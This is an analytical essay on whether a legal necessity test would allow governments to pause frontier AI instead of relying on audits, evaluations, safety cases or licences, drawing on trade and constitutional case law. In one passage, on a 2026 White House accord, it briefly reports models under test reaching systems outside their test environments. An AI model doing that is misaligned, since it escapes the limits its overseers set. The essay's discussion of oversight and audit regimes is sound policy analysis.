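# Audits, evaluations and AI pauses: judging necessity when reliability is uncertain

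## The necessity test and the measures being compared

Governments can limit the danger from advanced artificial intelligence in two broad ways. They can stop some of the work by temporarily forbidding companies to train or release certain systems, or they can let it continue and check it through tests, outside inspections or official permits. Both approaches mainly concern frontier AI, which Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Stopping work is usually more burdensome, because developers lose business and everyone else waits longer for any benefits the systems would bring. The practical question is whether a government may halt some AI development when it could require audits instead.

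Many legal systems would judge an AI pause under a doctrine called proportionality, which includes a necessity test. A restriction is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would achieve the aim equally well. Audits are plainly less restrictive than a pause, but it is much harder to say whether they would achieve the aim equally well, because nobody has established how reliably they detect dangerous systems. People who agree that this reliability is unknown can still disagree about whether a pause passes the test.

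### Proportionality and precaution

Courts use proportionality to decide whether the state may limit a right, such as a company's freedom to carry on its trade. De Hert (2024), in *Proportionality in Modern Regulatory States Confused about Priorities*, sets out the four steps as legal scholars present them. The state must pursue a legitimate aim. Its measure must be rationally connected to that aim, which lawyers call suitability. The measure must also be necessary, meaning there is "no less restrictive but equally effective alternative". Finally, in the balancing step, the public interest at stake must outweigh the seriousness of the restriction. An AI pause would aim to prevent a catastrophe, and few judges would dispute that aim. Suitability would depend on whether a pause lowers the risk at all, which it might not do if the work simply moved abroad. Audits matter at the necessity step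 because they might be a less restrictive but equally effective alternative to a pause.

Barak (2012), in *Necessity*, quotes an Israeli ruling that compares the necessity test to a staircase. The legislator starts on the lowest step, with the measure that limits the right least, and climbs only until the purpose can be achieved. The comparison includes hypothetical measures as well as existing ones, so a government cannot defend a ban by pointing out that no milder law exists. In one of Barak's examples, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a ban on certain rice-based sweets containing cocoa powder because a warning label would have protected shoppers equally well. Real judgments are often less orderly. De Hert argues that European judges like the language of structured proportionality but apply it with considerable leeway, while American courts instead use different levels of scrutiny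 for different kinds of restriction. A strict necessity argument can therefore show what a careful decision-maker ought to ask, but it is a poor predictor of how a given court would rule.

The precautionary principle permits governments to take protective measures before scientists have established how large a danger is. The standard European text is the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which concerns risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. In it, the Commission claimed a right to choose the level of protection, meaning how much risk to tolerate. Precautionary measures should be proportionate to that level, consistent with similar measures and open to review as new data arrive, and officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and doing nothing. The principle can also shift the burden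 of proof. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, explains that consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, but that authorities acting under the principle may, case by case, require the producer to prove that it is not. Majone (2002) objected that all this widens regulators' discretion, which they can use for protectionism as easily as to meet legitimate public concerns. The necessity test still applies, since a precautionary measure has to be proportionate, but an authority that tolerates very little risk will find fewer milder alternatives that meet its standard.

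### Six measures, from lightest to heaviest

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Here, evaluators use it to look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. The test restricts the developer very little, since it takes only some time and some access to the model. It leads to restrictions only if a rule attaches them to a bad result. Its usefulness then depends on its detection power, the probability that it flags a system that is in fact dangerous. A dangerous system that passes is a false negative, and its developer will release it with more confidence than before. Such testing is already part of American policy. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety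 review he abolished*.

A third-party audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues define it as outsiders verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. That access can include the inner workings of models, records of how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff. The developer gives up some secrecy and bears some cost, but it may continue its work. Besides dangerous models, the auditor looks for false statements, weak protection against theft, and undisclosed systems that the company runs only in-house. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust, and place the best current practice at the lowest level. Only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company,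 and they judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, because the systems keep changing.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, in which the developer explains why a system is safe enough for a stated use. Dangerous industries have long used the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they take the system out of service. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: the argument, the evidence, the objective and the scope. The objective is demanding because the developer must establish that the system is safe enough, and showing that it used the best available testing techniques does not establish this. Writing a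 safety case restricts nobody very much, but if a regulator makes its acceptance a condition of going ahead, the developer must stop whenever it cannot make the case. The reviewer has to notice gaps in the reasoning and evidence too weak to support the claims. Much of the evidence in a safety case is likely to come from capability evaluations.

A licence is official permission that a developer must obtain before it can lawfully train or release a system. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. Deployment licences resemble those in other high-risk fields. The argument for development licences is that a model could be stolen or leaked before anyone decides whether to deploy it. An applicant for a development licence might have to show adequate security, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each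 new training run. The paper cautions that such rules could be excessive for the systems of its day.

*Certified Safe* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, both told the US Senate that they favoured licensing requirements. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework under which regulators could audit companies that apply for a licence, and a more recent Senate proposal would also require approval before release. Licensing gives regulators the power to refuse approval, which an audit alone does not, but it adds no new way of finding danger. The licensing authority relies entirely on evaluations, audits and safety cases, so it will license a dangerous system whenever they all miss the danger.

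Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. To enforce pacing, a regulator has to know how quickly capabilities are rising at every leading developer, including in unreleased models. That requires good evaluations and honest reporting.

A pause halts a defined kind of AI development or release for a time or until a condition is met. Proposals vary widely in scope. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses both a short domestic pause, which could take advantage of the concentration of frontier development in the United States, and a long global moratorium. The moratorium would still allow some work, such as using narrow AI systems on problems in biology and medicine, and would allow more as understanding improved. Governments could lift it once humanity had "justified confidence" that advanced development would not cause a catastrophe.

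A pause is the heaviest of these measures because it applies to a whole category of work and stops harmless projects along with dangerous ones. The category can be very wide. Under the treaty text in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, governments would presume that any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits aims at artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a broad rule may well make inspection easier, because inspectors would only have to work out whether somebody is training a model, not whether that model is dangerous. They would still have to detect the training, which gets harder if developers go into hiding. Governments would also have to judge which models are dangerous when they want to know whether they can safely end the pause.

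### The choice in 2026

Both slowing down and checking had prominent backers in 2026, and some of the backers were the same people.

On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,386. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI respectively; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement.

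The signatories say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They argue that progress might then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need the option to buy time. But every company and country, they say, is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown across the whole frontier. They therefore ask the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. As Stan notes, they do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now.

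This evidence is awkward for both sides of the comparison. More than a thousand insiders, some of whom build and test these systems, think that ordinary safeguards may not keep up. One of them, Matthew Rahtz of Google, wrote that the recent pace had shocked him even after three years of work on capability evaluations. Yet the request makes sense only if the means of slowing the frontier do not exist yet, which is a serious limitation for pauses as well as for pacing. Sutskever commented that the idea works only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

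Two months later the White House went the other way. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term that Trump had chosen to replace "artificial intelligence" in federal documents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

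- Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

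The companies also committed to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (The News International, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of this kind, in which models under test reached systems outside their test environments.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its text leaves room for later legislation, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the administration was considering whether to give the commitments legal force. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasts Amodei, who told reporters that the accord was only "a start", with Trump's adviser David Sacks, who treated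 the work as finished.

Every layer of the accord depends on somebody noticing a problem. The board committee can act only on what the internal teams and the outside auditor report, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to stop training or withhold a model at a defined level of danger. But it would be unfair to judge audits in general by this one-page promise, because the necessity test includes hypothetical measures. A government that wanted to pause AI would have to compare the pause with the best audit law it could realistically pass, including compulsory access and penalties.

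### The argument for discounting audits and evaluations

Someone who favours a pause can concede that audits are milder and still deny that they are an equally effective alternative, meaning a less restrictive measure that would achieve the aim to the same degree. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A pause is necessary only if no milder measure is equally effective.
2. The effectiveness of a measure includes how sure a government can be that it works.
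3. The detection power of audits and evaluations is unproven.
4. A missed danger may be irreversible.
5. A pause is more dependable than audits and evaluations.
6. So audits and evaluations are not equally effective alternatives to a pause.

Line 1 states the necessity test, which anyone who accepts proportionality accepts. Line 2 is the first controversial step. Suppose the best estimates are that an audit regime and a pause would each prevent the same share of catastrophes, but the estimate for audits is close to a guess while the estimate for the pause is better supported. If only the estimates count, the two measures are equally effective, and the government must choose audits because they are milder. If confidence in the estimates also counts, the government may apply a reliability discount, treating audits as less effective because their performance is uncertain. The phrase "equally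 effective" is compatible with either approach, so choosing between them requires a separate argument.

Line 3 is only the claim that the detection power of audits is unproven, which is weaker than the claim that it is low. An audit that nobody has measured might be excellent, so line 3 cannot establish the conclusion by itself. A defender of audits can either produce evidence that the checks work or deny that missing evidence should count against them.

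The reason for treating the uncertainty as a defect is in line 4. Trying the milder measure first is sensible when a legislator can see it fail and then adopt a stricter one. If a warning label on sweets does not work, some shoppers buy the wrong thing, and parliament can bring in the ban next year. If an evaluation misses an AI system that goes on to cause a catastrophe, it may be too late to bring in the pause. The likelihood of this is disputed, but line 4 depends only on its being possible. However, many activities that governments allow could possibly lead to disaster, so the argument has to account for probability somewhere.

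Line 5 is needed because doubts about performance apply to both audits and pauses. A measure's dependability is how likely it is to achieve its intended effect in practice, given how well it is followed and enforced. A government that rates audits lower because they might miss something must also rate a pause lower, because a company might cheat or a rival country might refuse to join. If the two reductions were about the same size, the conclusion would not follow. The argument requires the pause to rate higher than audits after both reductions, and *Pacing the Frontier* has already given one reason to question whether it would.

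If all five premises hold, line 6 removes audits and evaluations from the list of milder alternatives, along with licences to the extent that a licensing authority relies on the same tests. Pacing, narrower restrictions and combinations of several measures remain, and a government would have to rule them all out before it could call a pause necessary. Even then it would not have shown that the pause is justified, because a court or legislature must still weigh the danger the pause averts against the harm it does, including delayed medicines, lost income and research that is never done. A three-month halt to one kind of training run and a worldwide moratorium lasting decades could each be the mildest way to reach some chosen level of protection, but they would fare very differently at this balancing step.

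## Equal effectiveness

The argument for discounting audits starts from the claims that a pause is necessary only if no milder measure is equally effective, and that a measure's effectiveness includes how sure a government can be that it works. Both claims seem reasonable, but how far they support discounting audits depends on what an audit regime would have to match, and how closely.

### What an alternative has to equal

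Measures against the same danger can differ in how much risk they remove when they work, how likely they are to work, and what share of the dangerous activity they cover. They can also differ in how soon they take effect and how long they last. An audit law and a pause would probably differ in all these ways.

The size of a measure's effect, its probability of working and its coverage can be combined into one figure, the risk that remains. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years is 10% if governments do nothing. A measure that is certain to remove nine tenths of the risk leaves 1%. A measure with a 90% chance of removing all of the risk and a 10% chance of removing none of it also leaves 1%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. So does a perfect check that covers only the developers responsible for nine tenths of the risk. These measures are equally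 effective for a government that cares only about the overall chance of catastrophe.

Timing is harder to merge, because its value depends on when the danger arrives. If somebody is going to train a dangerous system this winter, a six-month pause starting next month does more good than an audit law that takes two years to draft. If the dangerous training run is three years away, the pause will have ended by then and the audit law will be in force.

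This supports a modest version of premise 2, that a government should count the probability that a measure works as part of its effect. But the 1% figure already includes that probability. The argument for discounting audits needs a stronger version, which gives a reason to lower their estimated effect again because the 90% is itself a guess.

The wording of the necessity test does not provide one, so it is more useful to look at a case in which adjudicators had to compare a ban with a milder measure that might not have been reliable.

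### Canada's case for controlled use

A French decree that came into force on 1 January 1997 banned making, importing or selling asbestos and anything containing it. It temporarily exempted chrysotile, the type of asbestos France had mainly used, where no safer material could do the same job, and officials had to review the exemptions every year. Canada, which exported chrysotile, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). World trade law excuses some trade restrictions if they are "necessary" to protect human life or health. A restriction is not necessary if the country could reasonably be expected to use one that interferes less with trade. Lawyers call the dispute EC–Asbestos because the European Communities defended the decree on France's behalf.

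Canada's milder alternative was "controlled use". Workers would protect their airways, decontaminate their equipment and clothing, and use special tools and dense products that shed fewer fibres. The WTO's *European Communities* (2000), the report of the panel that first heard the case, records Canada's claim that controlled use "eliminates the risk just as effectively" as a ban, if any risk remained. Canada had figures to support this. According to the American workplace safety regulator, control measures brought the average exposure of workers handling asbestos-cement pipes down to about 0.0025 fibres per millilitre of air, roughly a fortieth of the limit that France had applied before the ban. Brazil supported Canada, arguing in its submission to the WTO that the ban would not make healthy people any safer than modern controlled use already did.

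The European Communities responded with the case of a roofer who used a grinder outdoors to repair asbestos-cement sheeting. His exposure peaked at 41 fibres per millilitre, about 400 times the old French limit. These figures are compatible with Canada's, since controlled use works much better when people follow its rules.

The WTO panel therefore considered the question sector by sector. It accepted that controls might succeed in mining and manufacturing, where a small number of workers stay in well-defined places. Even there, one expert thought enough exposure would remain to leave a significant risk of disease, and another said nobody could guarantee that fibre levels would stay below the old French limit. Control was much harder on building sites, because workers moved from one to the next, some had little training, and there were too many sites to supervise. Undeclared workers and amateurs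 doing repairs at home were outside any system of controls. Asbestos products also stay in place for decades, and during each later repair somebody might drill into them without a mask.

The panel concluded that in certain sectors the effectiveness of controlled use "still remains to be demonstrated", and that a health official might reasonably doubt whether it would achieve France's aim. But it did not let France reject controlled use merely because it was troublesome. It held that a country with advanced labour laws and specialised inspectors should be ready to commit money and staff in proportion to its health objectives. A rich government that wanted to pause AI could expect the same answer if it complained that audits were expensive to organise.

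Canada appealed, and the Appellate Body, which reviews panels' legal reasoning, upheld the finding in the WTO's *European Communities* (2001). Canada argued that the panel should have quantified the risk. The Appellate Body replied that a risk may be evaluated qualitatively, as the panel had done by establishing that the diseases were cancers and that nobody had found a safe threshold of exposure. Canada also argued that an alternative can be ruled out only if it is impossible to implement. The Appellate Body disagreed, saying that adjudicators should also consider how far the alternative contributes to the measure's goal, and should accept a measure as necessary more readily when the interest at stake is more important. The interest here was human life, which the Appellate Body called "vital and important in the highest degree".

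The decisive issue was France's chosen level of protection, a "halt" to the spread of asbestos-related health risks. Nobody disputed that a WTO member may choose its own level. The Appellate Body held that France could not reasonably be expected to adopt any alternative that would continue the risk it was trying to halt. Controlled use would leave some of that risk in place, so it did not qualify as a reasonable alternative. The substitute fibres might also be somewhat dangerous, but France could legitimately stop the spread of a highly risky product while allowing a less risky one in its place.

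The panel considered differences between measures in size, probability, coverage and duration, but not speed. It treated reasonable doubt about whether controls would work as a reason against relying on them, which gives premise 2 some support. But some of the doubt in the case came from a lack of proof, and some from positive evidence that controlled use fell short, such as the exposure that remained in well-run factories. The Appellate Body relied on both, so it never had to decide whether a government may reject an alternative when it knows only that nobody has measured its effectiveness, which is much closer to the position of AI audits.

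### From asbestos to AI

The comparison works well in one respect. Like controlled use, an audit regime is a set of good practices whose success depends on who follows them. A cooperative AI company that opens its records to inspectors is like the well-run factory. Somebody who modifies a stolen model in private, where no auditor will see it, is more like the amateur with a drill.

A ban on asbestos protects even amateurs, because they can no longer buy it. A pause on training would protect people less, because models they already have would keep working. France had a smaller version of this problem, since its decree could not remove the asbestos already in French buildings. Canada argued that this asbestos was the real danger.

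The evidence of harm is very different for asbestos and AI. International bodies had classified chrysotile asbestos as a carcinogen since 1977, and the experts who advised the panel put the death rate from the cancers in question at close to 100%. EPRS (2022), the European Parliament's research service, cites an estimate by two United Nations agencies that exposure to asbestos at work caused 209,481 deaths in 2016. An AI catastrophe is a forecast made by people who know the technology well, but nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate the risk.

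A forecast can carry some weight under the WTO's approach. Governments don't have to quantify a risk, and the Appellate Body added that they may rely in good faith on a minority opinion if it comes from "qualified and respected sources". The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* would probably count. But the panel said that less vigorous measures might have been justified if the danger had turned out smaller than the European Communities claimed. A government relying on EC–Asbestos would therefore have to argue for the size of the AI risk as well as its existence, and the case offers no support on size.

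The word "unproven" also meant something different in 1997. Several countries, including France itself, had tried controlled use with discouraging results, and the panel could cite a study of the continuing rise in British deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. That record was evidence that controlled use fell short. Many kinds of AI audit are unproven because hardly anyone has tried them, so they could still work very well.

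France could also allow builders to switch to cellulose, glass or polyvinyl alcohol fibres, and it kept exceptions for uses that had no safer substitute. Under an AI pause, some users could switch to older or narrower systems, but nothing on the market would replace the models developers were not allowed to build. The ban on asbestos was drastic for Canadian exporters but fairly cheap for everybody else, which made it easier to accept.

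A last reason for caution about the precedent is that an easy case is a weak guide to a hard one. Horn and Weiler write in *EC – Asbestos* that the outcome of the case was never seriously in doubt, and that many people suspected the Canadian government had brought it for domestic political reasons. The result did not depend on the ruling on necessity, since the Appellate Body also found that Canada had failed to prove any breach of the trade rules. The case does establish that a tribunal may compare an alternative with the level of protection a government has chosen, and may take doubts about the alternative's performance into account when it does so.

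### How close is close enough

Constitutional lawyers disagree about how strictly to read "equally". *Necessity and proportionality* (Bilchitz 2014) describes what it calls the strict interpretation, under which any shortfall in effectiveness disqualifies the alternative. Bilchitz traces its theoretical basis to the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who treats rights as principles that the state must realise as far as it can. If the state could achieve its goal just as fully while limiting a right less, it has not realised the right as far as it could, and the extra limitation serves no purpose. This reasoning applies only where the alternative achieves the goal in full. Otherwise there is a trade-off between the goal and the right, which the necessity test cannot resolve.

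Barak interprets equal effectiveness strictly. He requires an alternative to fulfil the law's purpose "at the same level of intensity and efficiency", and allows it to differ from the original measure only by limiting the right less. It also must not cost the state more money. Audits would have trouble meeting that condition regardless of their detection power, because a serious audit regime needs paid inspectors.

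One objection to requiring that alternatives be equally effective is that the most extreme measure would always pass the necessity test. A ban stops an activity more thoroughly than any other measure, so it will nearly always have some small advantage that lets it pass. The same reasoning favours a long ban over a short one. If a thirty-year worldwide moratorium removed slightly more risk than a ten-year one, the shorter moratorium would not be an equally effective alternative, and the longer one would pass.

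Bilchitz shows that courts do not consistently reason this way. In the German case about rice-based sweets, labels would not, strictly speaking, have protected shoppers as well as the ban did, because some shoppers never read labels and could still have mistaken the sweets for chocolate. Alexy approves of the judgment, but he describes the two measures as protecting consumers "broadly equally well", which is a looser test than the strict reading.

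Barak answers that an extreme measure can pass the necessity test and still fail at the balancing step. This happened in *Beit Sourik*, the Israeli Supreme Court's ruling on the route of the barrier between Israelis and Palestinians. The villagers proposed other routes that would have done less damage to their lives. The court accepted the army's view that these routes offered less security, and so found the army's route necessary. It then ruled against that route because the harm to the villagers was out of proportion to the benefit. On the strict reading, then, the most extreme measure always passes the necessity test, and judges can reject it only at the balancing step, where critics already complain that they have too much discretion.

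The strict reading can also cause the opposite problem. Bilchitz quotes the American judge Harry Blackmun, who said a judge would be "unimaginative indeed" if he could not think of something a little less drastic. For example, instead of making tobacco companies print warnings on their packets, a government could make them pay for an advertising campaign about smoking, which might well work better and would leave the packets unchanged. A court that took every such idea seriously would strike down almost every measure. In practice, courts avoid this by deferring to the legislature's view of what is necessary, which leaves the right with little protection.

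Bilchitz proposes a moderate interpretation in four steps:

1. The court identifies the feasible alternatives and explains what it means by feasible.
2. It keeps those that achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner", a phrase he takes from a 2009 judgment of Canada's Supreme Court.
3. It estimates how much each of them would limit the right.
4. It asks which is best overall, considering both the objective and the right.

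A harsher measure can therefore be unnecessary even when the milder alternative is somewhat less effective, if the gain for the right outweighs the loss to the objective. Bilchitz argues that the Israeli court could have used this approach to reject the army's route as unnecessary.

The first step matters for AI because the audits worth comparing with a pause mostly do not exist yet. Bilchitz's model is a South African case about whipping young offenders, in which the state argued that it lacked the staff and facilities for other punishments. The court considered these practical limits, but it also said that the state ought to make resources available, and it found alternatives such as community service. A government that had never funded audits could hardly justify a pause by saying that audits were unavailable. It might still say that nobody yet knows how to do the most demanding kinds,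 and money alone would not solve that problem.

Dieter Grimm, another legal scholar, objects to this kind of approach. He thinks judges who weigh values during the necessity test risk deceiving themselves by presenting a value judgment as a neutral finding. Bilchitz replies that choosing which alternatives to consider and describing the objective involve value judgments anyway. He also thinks this leaves enough to decide at the balancing step. His example, taken from Grimm, is a law that lets the police shoot someone dead when that is the only way to protect property. No milder measure would save the property, so the law is necessary, and judges can consider whether property is worth a life only at the balancing step.

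Bilchitz is right on at least one point in this exchange, which is that how a government describes its objective can decide the whole comparison. edie's *WTO upholds French asbestos ban* reported that after the ruling Canada's natural resources minister, Ralph Goodale, said his country achieved "the same health protection objectives" through controlled use. He had a case if the objective was to protect health, but not if it was to halt the spread of the risk. Similarly, an AI law could aim to prevent catastrophes, in which case audits are at least candidates for an equally effective alternative. Or it could aim to prevent anyone from training a model above a certain size, in which case only a ban will do and the definition of the objective has already settled the necessity test. A government that may choose its own level of protection has to choose it before looking at what the ban achieves,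 because otherwise it can make any measure necessary. Aiming for zero risk is the extreme version of this problem and raises difficulties of its own.

### Steel's efficiency requirement

The philosophy of precaution offers a way to compare measures that need not be equally effective. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel interprets proportionality as two requirements, consistency and efficiency. On his account, under a precautionary rule, a certain amount of evidence for a certain kind of harm justifies a certain precaution. Consistency forbids a precaution that the same rule would also recommend against. For instance, if the mere possibility of catastrophe justifies banning an activity, it also rules out any ban that might cause a catastrophe. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly of the precautions that can be "consistently recommended".

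Costs are compared only among measures that the rule recommends, so a measure it does not recommend is excluded however cheap it is. If the rule calls for bringing the risk below some target, the efficient choice is the cheapest measure that meets the target, and exceeding the target is no advantage. The target has to come from the rule, because efficiency does not determine how much protection is enough. Steel also warns against comparing efficiency in a way that makes scientific uncertainty a reason for continual delay, so a government would not have to wait for perfect data on audits before it acted.

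Manson's review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* criticizes Steel for not defining terms such as "catastrophic", although his rules depend on them. Two people could therefore apply the consistency requirement to an AI pause and disagree about whether the economic damage counts. Manson also worries that Steel's approach counts the same harm two or three times, because precaution affects how scientists assess the evidence, then which kind of rule the government adopts, and then the rule itself. A regulator could make this mistake with audits by setting a very low tolerance for risk because AI is poorly understood, and then marking audits down for the same reason. Each step could be defensible alone, but somebody has to check that the same ignorance isn't counted twice.

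### A 90% licence against a 95% ban

Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if governments do nothing. A licensing scheme would cut that risk by 90%, to 1%, and a ban would cut it by 95%, to 0.5%. The licensing scheme is milder and cheaper, and we are assuming for now that both figures are known to be right.

| Reading | Does the licence rule out the ban? |
|---|---|
| Strict | No. It removes less risk, so the ban is necessary and goes on to the balancing step. |
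| Chosen level of protection: at most 1% | Yes. The licence meets the level, so the ban is unnecessary. |
| Chosen level of protection: at most 0.5% | No. Only the ban meets the level. |
| Moderate | Perhaps. The licence achieves the aim substantially, so the court must weigh the difference. |
| Steel's efficiency | Yes, if the precautionary rule recommends both measures, because the licence costs less. |

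On the strict reading, a licence that removed 94.9% of the risk would also fail, because the size of the gap is irrelevant. If the test is instead the government's chosen level of protection, the result depends on how high that level is. If the government demanded a complete halt to the risk, as France did, even the ban would fall short.

The moderate reading depends most on the facts. The licence leaves twice as much risk as the ban, although 90% and 95% sound close. Suppose that the catastrophe has a one in ten chance of happening and would kill ten million people. The ban then prevents 50,000 more deaths on average than the licence, and a court might well think that worth a heavy restriction. If the original risk were one in a thousand, the ban would prevent only 500 more deaths on average, and the licence would look much better. A court cannot weigh the two measures this way without some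 estimate of the original risk, which is what people disagree about most.

Premise 1 holds on all of these readings, but the argument also depends on the step from "audits are not equally effective" to "audits are no obstacle to a pause", and that step is valid only on the strict reading. If a level of protection has been chosen, audits that protect less than a pause may still meet it. On the moderate reading, audits may be better overall even though they are less effective.

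Suppose now that the licence's effect is uncertain, and that it is equally likely to remove 80% or 100% of the risk. On average it still removes 90% and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe. A government that aims to keep the overall chance of catastrophe at or below 1% can accept the licence, but one that wants to be confident that the remaining risk is no higher than 1% cannot, because there is an even chance that it will be 2%. The ban satisfies both governments if it is well established that it removes 95% of the risk. So premise 2, in the strong form that the argument needs, holds for a government that has promised assurance but fails for one that has promised only a good average. The asbestos panel leaned towards assurance. It asked whether controlled use could ensure that France achieved its aim, and noted that nobody could guarantee the exposure limit. The panel also had decades of evidence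 about what happened when the controls failed.

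## Burden and standard of proof for an untested alternative

The licence in the last example was known to be equally likely to remove 80% or 100% of the risk. Nobody knows the odds for a real audit regime, but a court that hears a challenge to a pause still has to rule. It relies on the burden of proof, which determines which side loses if the evidence is inadequate, and the standard of proof, which determines how strong the evidence has to be.

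Both rules matter a great deal to the argument for discounting audits, because its third premise is only that the detection power of audits is unproven. That premise is nearly enough to justify the pause if a developer has to prove that audits work, but it doesn't help if the government has to prove that they don't.

### One pause under four rules of proof

Suppose a country bans training AI models above a certain size for eighteen months. A developer challenges the ban, offering instead to let outside auditors examine every large training run and to stop whenever they find a dangerous ability. Nobody has measured how often such audits miss dangerous abilities. After hearing the experts, the judges think there is a 60% chance that audits would protect the public as well as the ban would. Real judges seldom give percentages, but a number makes it easier to compare the rules.

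The pause would have its best chance of being upheld in Germany. In April 2021 the German parliament passed the "federal emergency brake", a set of restrictions that took effect automatically wherever a city or district had more than 100 new Covid-19 infections per 100,000 residents in a week. A household could meet only one person from outside it, and most people had to stay at home from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. The Federal Constitutional Court (2021) unanimously upheld both rules. It held that a milder measure makes a restriction unnecessary only if it is "clearly established" that the milder measure is equally effective in every respect, and only if that measure does not shift the burden onto other people.

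One alternative was to let people meet if they wore masks, kept their distance and opened windows. The court accepted that such precautions reduce infection, but found no reliable evidence that they reduce it as much as keeping people apart. It added that people might break the rules, deliberately or by accident, and that some risk would remain even if everyone obeyed. The lack of evidence counted against the milder measure, although the court also had these other reasons to think it less effective.

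Our developer would almost certainly lose under this rule. A 60% chance means audits are more likely than not to be good enough, but this is well short of clearly established.

The German court did set limits, saying that when a restriction is serious, the state may not simply interpret factual uncertainty to the disadvantage of the people whose rights it restricts. Because lives were in danger and reliable knowledge was hard to get, the court asked only whether parliament's forecast was "tenable". In discussing whether the restrictions worked at all, it also warned that a legislature can lose some of this leeway over time if it fails to improve its data. The emergency brake lasted only about two months. A government that kept renewing an AI pause without ever funding a trial of audits would be in a weaker position than the German parliament was.

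The WTO's Appellate Body explained how world trade law treats possible alternatives to a restriction in *US–Gambling* (2005), in which Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws against online betting. The country defending a restriction must make a case that it is necessary, but does not have to examine every possible alternative. If the complaining country names an alternative, the defending country must show that its own measure is still necessary, or that the alternative is not reasonably available given the level of protection it seeks.

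Only governments can bring WTO cases, so the developer's home country would have to complain, and the pause would have to restrict trade, perhaps by also banning foreign AI services. Once the complainant had proposed audits as an alternative, the pausing country would have to explain why they were not good enough. It could argue that a 40% chance of audits falling short was too high if its chosen level of protection required confidence. That argument would be much harder to make if it had promised only to lower the risk substantially.

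*US–Gambling* also shows the risk of offering an unfinished alternative. The panel had faulted the United States for not negotiating with Antigua before restricting its betting services. The Appellate Body disagreed because the results of negotiations are uncertain and can't be compared with a ban. A promise to invent better audits during the next year looks rather like an offer to negotiate. A tribunal could at least compare the pause with a defined procedure that named auditors could start next week.

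The EU's rule puts more of the burden of proof on the state. Scotland passed a law in 2012 to set a minimum price for alcohol, initially planned at 50 pence per unit. Drinks producers argued that higher alcohol taxes would achieve the same aim with less interference in trade. In *La loi écossaise introduisant un prix minimum de vente par unité d’alcool* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that the Scottish law breached EU law if Scotland could introduce less restrictive tax measures instead. The court left the Scottish judges to decide whether it could.

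The UK Supreme Court's *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017) quotes the European Court of Justice's reasoning on proof. National authorities must show, with evidence and analysis, that less restrictive measures could not achieve the objective, but they do not have to prove positively that "no other conceivable measure" would do as well. The European Court of Justice had already applied this limit when it upheld an Italian ban on motorcycles towing trailers. National judges then examine whether the state's evidence reasonably supports its conclusion. They may take into account scientific uncertainty and the fact that the Scottish scheme would lapse after six years unless the parliament renewed it.

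The UK Supreme Court unanimously upheld Scotland's minimum price for alcohol because Scotland had studied the specific alternative its opponents proposed, a tax increase. Researchers at the University of Sheffield modelled both policies and estimated that the minimum price would eventually prevent 117 deaths a year among people who drank at hazardous or harmful levels. Taxes would have to rise by 28% to prevent as many. Even then, they would do less for the heaviest drinkers living in poverty, whom the law particularly aimed to help, and would cut consumption slightly more among moderate drinkers. Scotland had not yet tried the minimum price, so this was a comparison between forecasts.

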